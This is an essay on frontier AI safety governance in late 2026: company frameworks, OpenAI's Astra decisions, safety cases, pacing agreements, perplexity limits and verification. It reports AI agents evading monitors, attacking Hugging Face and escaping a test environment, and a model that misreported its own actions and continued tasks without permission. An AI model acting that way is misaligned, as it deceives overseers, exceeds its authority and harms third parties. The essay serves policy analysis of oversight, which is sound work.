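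OpenAI released Astra on the day it published these findings. It argued that Astra had evaded the monitors largely because testers told it to, and that in other tests Astra violated security restrictions less often than Sol. This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI made it after seeing the results. A commitment would have required OpenAI to state beforehand how large a decline it would accept. The closest thing in its framework is a research category called "undermining safeguards", whose suggested response is to confirm that the safeguards still work despite what testers found. Even a strict monitoring rule would miss users who disguise a harmful project as a series of innocent requests, and anything thieves did with a stolen copy.

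The broadest trigger is an unexplained jump in a test score. The company forecasts a range for each test before training, and must stop and investigate if a score comes out above the range and nobody can explain why. With 100 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of exceeding its range by luck, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm per model. The company could therefore repeat a surprising test with new questions and stop only if the result held up.

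This rule would have applied to the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026, whether or not anyone thought solving puzzles was dangerous. It can't detect a jump in something that no test measures, or steady growth that stays within the forecast each time. It also rewards vague forecasts, because a company that predicts "between 5% and 95%" will almost never have to stop. One remedy is to limit the width of the range and treat an ability as present when nobody can forecast it that precisely.

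OpenAI has a weak version of this rule. Its framework requires the company to test minor updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but doesn't require it to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much stronger rule for behaviour during training and testing. When the monitoring system detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they don't know what the model was trying to do. The same default could apply to test scores, with a deadline of days instead of minutes.

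A trigger based on test scores probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because no test measured group attacks. Monitoring might have prevented it, but OpenAI wrote afterwards that it hadn't been monitoring every run in which models used tools. OpenAI also later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time and found that they would have prevented the attack. A general rule to keep as many of those safeguards as possible during internal tests might have prevented it, even if nobody foresaw what the agents would do, although a test of hacking ability requires switching some of them off.

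### The companies' frameworks in late 2026

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the High level makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. The Critical level is for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent", and it requires safeguards during development as well. It covers such threats only if they belong to one of the three categories. If a model reaches the Critical level in any category, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

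On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach than its April 2025 framework provided, and Axios reported the plan in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company has since published training guidelines and an overview of its safety measures, but it doesn't appear to have replaced the framework.

Anthropic has moved furthest from if-then commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company's original 2023 policy set out a series of increasing safety levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

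Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, now consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and risk reports with provision for external review. In an update after version 3.0, Anthropic made it clearer that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but every company has that freedom, so outsiders cannot rely on it.

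Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and tests whether its models are getting close to one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to the text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). This settles in advance who decides, but leaves much of the response to be worked out after the alert. In the 2024 version of this policy, if a model reached the threshold before its safeguards were ready, Google could pause development or release, or it could "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, without pausing.

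### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development, and it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI was right to act before it had proof.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the rating and gave the evidence for it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In exercises led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a web page, and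 gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, but it halted only part of that work. After the Hugging Face attack, it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before confirming the rating, and released Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced security functions.

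Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework doesn't state where the company has to specify the safeguards, and OpenAI described them publicly in the same post that confirmed the rating. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it didn't promise to. More seriously, OpenAI had left the Critical response blank for nearly 16 months, then worked out what would be sufficient in a few weeks while also preparing the model for release. A commitment to halt "until we have specified safeguards" lets the company resume as soon as it has written safeguards it finds acceptable.

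Still, the commitment probably did some good. OpenAI reports that the stricter security requirements caused great cost and delay to its research. It also trained Astra to resist misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Nobody can tell how much of this OpenAI would have done without a written threshold, partly because the embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack might have prompted it to act anyway.

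Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI treated the decision as separate from its training pause that month, which IT之家 reports lasted 11 days.

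The published capability thresholds didn't require OpenAI to hold the model back, since they set no limit on dishonesty or on exceeding instructions. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. People who prefer judgement to fixed rules can fairly cite this case, especially since OpenAI made the decision when, in Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic had a clear lead. But less than a month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite finding it harder to monitor. No published rule explains why OpenAI accepted one deterioration but not the other, so outsiders can't predict how it will respond to the next one.

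### Objections to the frameworks, and the companies' replies

Many of the important words are vague. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that without a stated level of assurance this "isn't much of a commitment". The framework gives no way to tell whether Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% was good enough. At that rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other layers of protection for this reason, including classifiers that detect misuse, but it doesn't set a passing score for the whole system either.

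OpenAI responds that it makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The perfect score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI couldn't trust, supports its reasoning that any single score can mislead. But a company can use its judgment and still write down beforehand which results would make it refuse to release a model.

The companies also judge themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and they are available. OpenAI says that it publishes its reasoning for major releases and that any employee can report a suspected violation. METR's template has stronger checks, with a yearly audit and an outside body that must approve decisions to continue training. Karnofsky thought from the start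 that commitments would need independent auditors and eventually regulation, because he didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities.

Regulation has begun, but it may not cover the most important promises. OpenAI uses a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It names this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under SB 53. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might therefore not lead to a fine.

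Some clauses let a company relax its safeguards when a rival behaves worse. OpenAI may do this if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on competitors. The argument for such clauses is that a careful company gains nothing by falling behind a careless one, and Karnofsky recommended them for early voluntary commitments. But if every company adopted OpenAI's version, a single careless developer could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its level, unless they took the condition about overall risk seriously. Companies can reduce this problem by agreeing on shared triggers.

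Finally, a company can rewrite its commitments when they become inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy reflected more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and was meant to make its decisions more transparent. Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He correctly pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He had also called early commitments experiments as far back as 2024. But he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it as soon as it becomes difficult to keep, even if the company has been open about that from the beginning.

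In its 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks, arguing that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm and mostly needed solutions from society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that a company has to track risks long before they become problems. This is a strong objection for unanticipated capabilities, because a company that stops testing an ability will be slow to notice when it grows.

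*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues more broadly that people get used to each new ability and raise the threshold for acting. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done those things or come close, and the post argues that companies should now act as if they had made the promise. But people in 2020 knew less about which behaviour was dangerous, and some of their triggers would have been as misplaced as the worry about GPT-2. A company should be able to correct a bad trigger, but not while a decision about a model depends on it. METR's template has a committee approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect. A stricter rule would apply changes only to models whose training hasn't yet begun.

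### Making the developer prove that a model is safe

Under an if-then commitment, a developer can continue until a test shows that its model has reached the trigger, so if the tests miss an ability, the planned response doesn't happen. A safety case instead requires the developer to show that a system is safe enough before going ahead, so a lack of evidence is a reason to wait. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as releasing it.

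The developer starts with the claim that the system is safe enough, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. For a model that could automate AI research, METR's template lets the developer argue that the model can't cause the harm, that people would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. For the hundred copies in the earlier example, a company might claim that it has identified the serious ways they could do damage, that tests rule out most of these, that isolation and monitoring would prevent the rest, and that the monitors work. If the company is 95% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, it can be only 81% sure that all four are true.

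METR's template also requires a safety case before each larger training run. The company uses test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour to argue that the next model won't pass a dangerous threshold without the right safeguards. An outside organisation has to approve the argument, and the company may train only as far as it allows. Because this happens before training, it can prevent a dangerous model from being created, but it relies on forecasts of specific abilities, and those forecasts are often poor.

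On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover use inside the company or public release. As Mowshowitz summarises them, staff should write down their dissent before a run, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve the run. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto. According to IT之家, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced a safety-case process in November that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and the company accepted that this would slow its releases. The three approvers in the September guidelines all work for OpenAI, so the company both has to make the safety argument and decides whether it is good enough.

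The weakest part of any safety case for a model with unknown abilities is the claim that the developer has identified every serious danger. Mowshowitz raises this objection to OpenAI's guidelines, which he thinks rely too much on lists. A developer can support the claim with some evidence from open-ended testing, such as an estimate of how often new behaviours are still appearing. It can also rely less on its list of dangers by arguing from what the model can access. A model with no connection to the outside world can't attack another company's network, even if it is very good at hacking and nobody knows it.

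That argument fails if the model can get out of its isolated environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of a test environment, and on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured DNS system, the service that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend using copies of the newest models, saved during training, to attack the company's own test environments and find gaps. A developer would need to repeat this as each model improved, because a newer model may get past isolation that held against earlier ones.

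## Agreeing with rivals and governments before the capability exists

A company that stops development at its own capability threshold can lose customers and staff to a rival that continues. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, gives this uncertainty as a reason for shared standards. An agreement can reduce the disadvantage of stopping, but companies will find it much easier to sign one before any of them has the capability.

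### Why an early agreement is easier

Imagine two companies working towards the same powerful kind of AI, each equally likely to get there first. They can race, or they can agree to go more slowly and share the benefits. The payoffs here are invented:

| | Leader gets | Follower gets | Chance that both get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 10 | 15% |
| Agreement | 75 | 45 | 5% |

The last column shows the chance of a disaster that ruins both. Before either company knows who will lead, each expects 0.85 × (100 + 10) ÷ 2, or 46.75, from racing. Each expects 0.95 × (75 + 45) ÷ 2, or 57, from the agreement, so both should sign.

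Once one company is clearly ahead, it expects 85 (0.85 × 100) from racing and 71.25 (0.95 × 75) from the agreement, so it would refuse terms it would have accepted a year earlier. The follower would still much prefer the agreement (42.75, against 8.5 from racing), but it can't have one unless the leader agrees to it.

The companies should therefore agree while they are still unsure who will lead. They also need to make the agreement binding, because whichever company ends up ahead will gain 13.75 by breaking it. To deter that company, the penalty has to exceed 13.75, or 55 if the company thinks it has only a one in four chance of being caught.

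The companies don't have to be evenly matched. In this example, a company gains by signing as long as it puts its own chance of leading below about 71%. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, both will refuse, although at least one of them must be wrong.

A late agreement is still possible if the follower accepts worse terms. A leader offered 90, with 30 for the follower, would slightly prefer that to racing. The leader would also accept the original terms if it came to believe that racing carried more than about a 29% chance of disaster. A frightening accident can raise a leader's estimate of the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But waiting for an accident with a capability nobody has anticipated would be reckless, because nobody can say how bad the first one will be.

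Two arms agreements fit the pattern. At The Hague in 1899, when nobody could yet drop explosives from balloons to much effect, governments banned the practice for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, military aviation looked promising, and France, Germany and Russia didn't sign. The two superpowers accepted a ban on stationing nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before either had put any there. That ban had no end date and is still in force. Two cases can't establish a rule, and many early proposals came to nothing.

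The calculation also counts a disaster only as a loss to the two companies, though most of the victims would probably have no connection with either. Governments therefore have a reason to press for an agreement even when both companies would rather race.

### Promising away a prize that nobody has won

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) applies similar reasoning to money. It proposes that AI companies make a legally binding promise to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. A company that signs while such profits seem unlikely gives up little compared with one that already has them.

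"The Windfall Clause" includes an illustrative scale on which a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would give away about $251 billion. The clause doesn't specify which invention must produce the profits, so it would cover profits from one that nobody had foreseen.

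The clause is meant to spread the benefits of AI and contains no safety rule, but it could make racing less attractive. In the two-company example, suppose the clause took 20 of the leader's 100 and nothing from a leader that got 75. Racing would then be worth 68 to the leader, less than the agreement would be worth. But the clause would have to take four-fifths of everything above 75, and few shareholders would accept that rate.

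The time when this promise was easy to make may already have passed. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. It completed the sale in November, raising $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors who bought shares expecting enormous profits have a strong interest in keeping those profits.

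### What the companies proposed in late 2026

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the annual growth of AI capability to a certain rate, with an international authority inspecting the most powerful projects. In the same year, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a scheme for responding to unexpected dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test for such capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and the other developers are told, so that they can pause similar work too. They resume once they have studied the capability and put adequate precautions in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor, or a law.

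Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. The calculation above suggests a reason to disagree, since companies could have used those years to settle the terms of a later slowdown. By September 2026, he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

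Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

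Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Some of the support came from inside the companies. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for the ability to pace AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to define the limits. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of several of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems.

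Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68. He says he doesn't know which abilities will appear in that range and that today's tests may not cover them. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. He thinks AI could produce a burst of improvements in training methods as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up.

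This agreement covers unanticipated capabilities because its limit applies even though nobody knows what lies beyond it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he didn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Developers could make the agreement specific by requiring, for example, that a monitor detect 95% of the sabotage attempts that an outside team hides among ordinary work, with false alarms on no more than 1% of the ordinary work.

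Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system, one that shared its developers' aims, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They also proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity and other evaluations would help define the thresholds, and the test for passing the first would focus on monitorability. Altman called this "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and said the details would matter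 a lot.

Amodei (2026) published more specific proposals on the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself. Under the last element, the government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted by WPXI).

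The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted only 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

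A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days sets them back by W × (1 − 1/s) days. That gives:

| Speed with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from 14 days | Delay from 60 days | Delay from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
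| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The delay is longest when the new model is a big improvement, which is when people most need time to examine it. The rule also doesn't require anyone to identify a dangerous ability first. But 14 days is about the time METR needs for a single evaluation, so Anthropic's version leaves little time to act on a worrying result.

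### How well perplexity would work as a shared limit

Perplexity has some advantages as the basis for a limit. Models can't reach a perfect score on it, as they have on many tests, so it can keep measuring improvement. Developers can track it throughout training and forecast it beforehand, so a company could know months in advance that its next model would cross a limit, and could stop partway if the forecast was wrong. A limit on training compute would miss improvements that get more from the same compute. For that reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

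Like any measure of loss, though, the score depends on the test text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. OpenAI's figures come from its own code, which may be more like its own models' training data than a rival's. A company whose models excelled at biology but not at programming would look less advanced on this measure than it is. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off his graph because their skill at predicting code is a poor indicator of their general ability.

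Differences in tokens can even reverse a comparison. Suppose two companies test their models on the same passage of 4,000 bytes (a byte is roughly one character of English):

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Average loss per token | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Total loss | 800 | 825 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.298 |

Company B has crossed a limit of 0.70 per token and Company A hasn't, even though Company A's model predicts the passage better. The last row corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes (and by 0.693, to convert it to bits). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that developers might have to report bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft could directly compare its own MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, only because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI had let Microsoft use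 the test text. By Suleyman's account, that score put MAI-2 Base close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers usually want to look more capable than they are on a test, but a shared limit gives them a reason to look less capable. If the limit were per token, Company A could divide the same passage into 800 longer tokens and report 1.0 without changing how well its model predicted the text. Even with bits per byte, it could leave material similar to the test out of its training data, or submit an earlier copy of the model. An assessor would have to run the final weights on several kinds of secret text, and use new text each time in case models had already seen the old. The assessor could run one unchanged older model on every new text to check whether that text was easier or harder than the last.

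A more basic problem is that perplexity leaves out whatever a model gains after its initial training. This also weakens forecasts based on loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, write complicated programs and use tools. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed all of these advances. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a similar point about scaffolds and the computing power used to run a system. Each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had the same perplexity whether it worked alone or with hundreds of others.

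Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, either. Moving from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so equally spaced limits could each allow a larger leap than the last.

Perplexity scores also don't correspond naturally to levels of human intelligence, which makes them awkward for limiting how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people predict the next token less well than even quite small language models. AI passed people on this measure years ago, so such a limit would need a different test.

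Several of the objections concern how much perplexity explains. Mowshowitz doubts that the improvement in perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that OpenAI's method of measurement may have produced the graph's shape. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. This is a fair criticism of using perplexity as a forecast, but it also supports a general limit, because developers have reason to pause and check their models if nobody can say which capabilities will appear after the next score.

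Perplexity would therefore work better as one of several triggers for joint testing than as the sole definition of a limit. Developers could agree to begin joint testing when a model crosses a stated score in bits per byte, when agents using it pass a stated time horizon, or when it speeds up AI research by a stated factor, whichever happens first. A company that kept its model's perplexity high and invested in reinforcement learning would then reach one of the other thresholds.

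Companies may also do better to agree on the rule before publishing their scores, because a company that learns it is well ahead has less reason to sign. OpenAI has already published its scores, and Mowshowitz is pressing Anthropic to do the same, although he thinks securities law may prevent it until the quiet period after Anthropic's flotation ends on 14 December. Publication lets outsiders see how fast models are improving, which is probably worth more than keeping companies from learning their rank, but it makes signing early more urgent.

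### What companies and governments have agreed

Existing agreements are much weaker than these proposals. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Four days later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

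| | Seoul commitments | White House accord | US-China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 16 companies at first, including China's Zhipu AI | The US president, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | The US and Chinese governments |
| Duties | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; don't develop or release a model whose risks can't be kept below them | Keep internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee | Communicate about AI incidents and hold further talks |
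| Verification | Mostly the companies' own publications | The external auditor, with a federal official to oversee the accord | No inspection announced |
| Sanctions | None | None; the accord is voluntary | None announced |

The Seoul commitments contain the most demanding promise of the three, to abandon a model if its risks can't be controlled, but each company chooses its own thresholds. The frameworks that followed are the ones Stelling and colleagues scored so low. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, no body set up at Seoul had the power to object.

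The White House accord adds an outside auditor, which is an improvement if the auditor has enough access, but it sets no common capability threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat the accord as a starting point. Altman thinks a discussion of perplexity could serve its aim of common standards, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Of the three, the incident channel may be the most useful in the first hours after a surprise. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese hospitals without anyone ordering it, the two governments would need a quick way to establish that it wasn't an act of war. They could agree on the channel probably because it requires the least of them. Neither would have to stop anything or admit an inspector.

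### Writing terms for events that nobody can name

An agreement about unanticipated capabilities can't list them, and whatever measure it uses instead may soon be out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the second point against laws that single out models by characteristics such as training compute. They would regulate large AI developers as businesses, as American law does with banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. A duty to report any serious surprise could then apply to everything a company built. But somebody would still have to decide when a surprise was serious enough to stop work.

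A renegotiation clause can help keep an agreement's measures up to date. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, at first required rich countries only to halve their use of certain chemicals over about a decade. Two-thirds of its parties can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds the rest. Within three years, the parties had agreed to phase the original chemicals out altogether. Governments agreed to a modest start because they could see how much it would cost them, and the procedure let them respond to better evidence.

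Renegotiation also brings back the problem that early agreement solves, because by then one party may know that it is ahead. In the two-company example, the leading company would gain 13.75 if the talks failed and the agreement lapsed, so it would have an incentive to make them fail. If the old limit instead stays in force until everyone agrees on a new one, a follower can hold the leader back indefinitely, even after the danger has passed.

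The parties could reduce both risks by restricting what they may reopen. They could let a technical panel revise the tests and required safeguards at fixed intervals, but not the duty to stop or the division of benefits. The panel could also raise a limit without unanimous consent once a developer had met the conditions for passing it. If a new ability appeared that no clause covered, the agreement could require a short automatic pause, such as 14 days, which the panel could end sooner. The pause would start without the parties first having to agree about the ability, and its short length would limit the harm from a false alarm.

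### Checking that everyone complies

Outsiders can't yet verify the voluntary steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on Amodei's November essay, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training its next model or will see when training begins. The 14-day rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic itself decides what counts. This is a serious weakness, because a better method for monitoring models may also be a better method for training them. The same commentary notes that Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. So the delay is probably real, but that doesn't help a rival decide whether to wait as well.

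Embedded evaluators are meant to detect whether a company is using a new model too soon, which they can do if they see its training schedule, computer logs and internal messages. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also expects that a company that wants to mislead could easily game a mandatory risk report.

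An evaluator's independence matters as much as its access. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points to connections between METR's funders and people at Anthropic, and reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size gives a firm a financial reason to avoid displeasing its client, though neither the contract nor the connections show that an evaluation was biased. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the evaluators. Evaluators would also need the right to publish without the company's approval, which METR didn't have when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol.

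A neutral assessor can also protect companies' secrets. It could run each company's model on the same hidden text and report only whether the model had crossed the limit. Rivals would learn neither the score nor how the company achieved it. The companies would still have to trust the assessor with access to their models, which are their most valuable property.

Verification between countries is harder because a government can hide a training project from foreign inspectors much more easily than a company can hide one from on-site evaluators. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy use would help, and large data centres are hard to conceal. But an inspector who sees a data centre running at full power can't tell from that whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, the inspector would need the information that each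 country most wants to keep from the other.

Even good verification only reveals that somebody has broken the agreement, and the other parties still have to impose a penalty. In the example, that penalty grows rapidly as detection gets less likely. A company could forfeit money it had deposited with a third party, or lose access to government contracts or advanced chips. Countries have fewer ways to punish each other, so a notice period may be more realistic for them. A country that intended to leave the agreement would have to announce it 90 days ahead, which would give the others time to prepare.

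### Competition law and the charge of forming a cartel

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they make. Good intentions don't necessarily excuse such agreements. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. A regulator could view an agreement to hold back better AI models similarly.

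Agreeing on how to test a model carries less legal risk for companies than agreeing on when to release it, but a limit on development affects both. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. The Defense Production Act, an American law on supplies for national emergencies, already lets companies that join a government-approved voluntary agreement use that as a defence against antitrust claims. A new law imposing the limit on everyone would avoid the antitrust problem more completely, and Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method.

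He also wants companies to begin before such a law exists. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" because legislation takes time. This voluntary cooperation raises the strongest suspicion of a cartel. The American Conservative argues that burdensome rules would protect established companies like Anthropic from newcomers that couldn't afford to comply. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially when the company that is winning proposes it.

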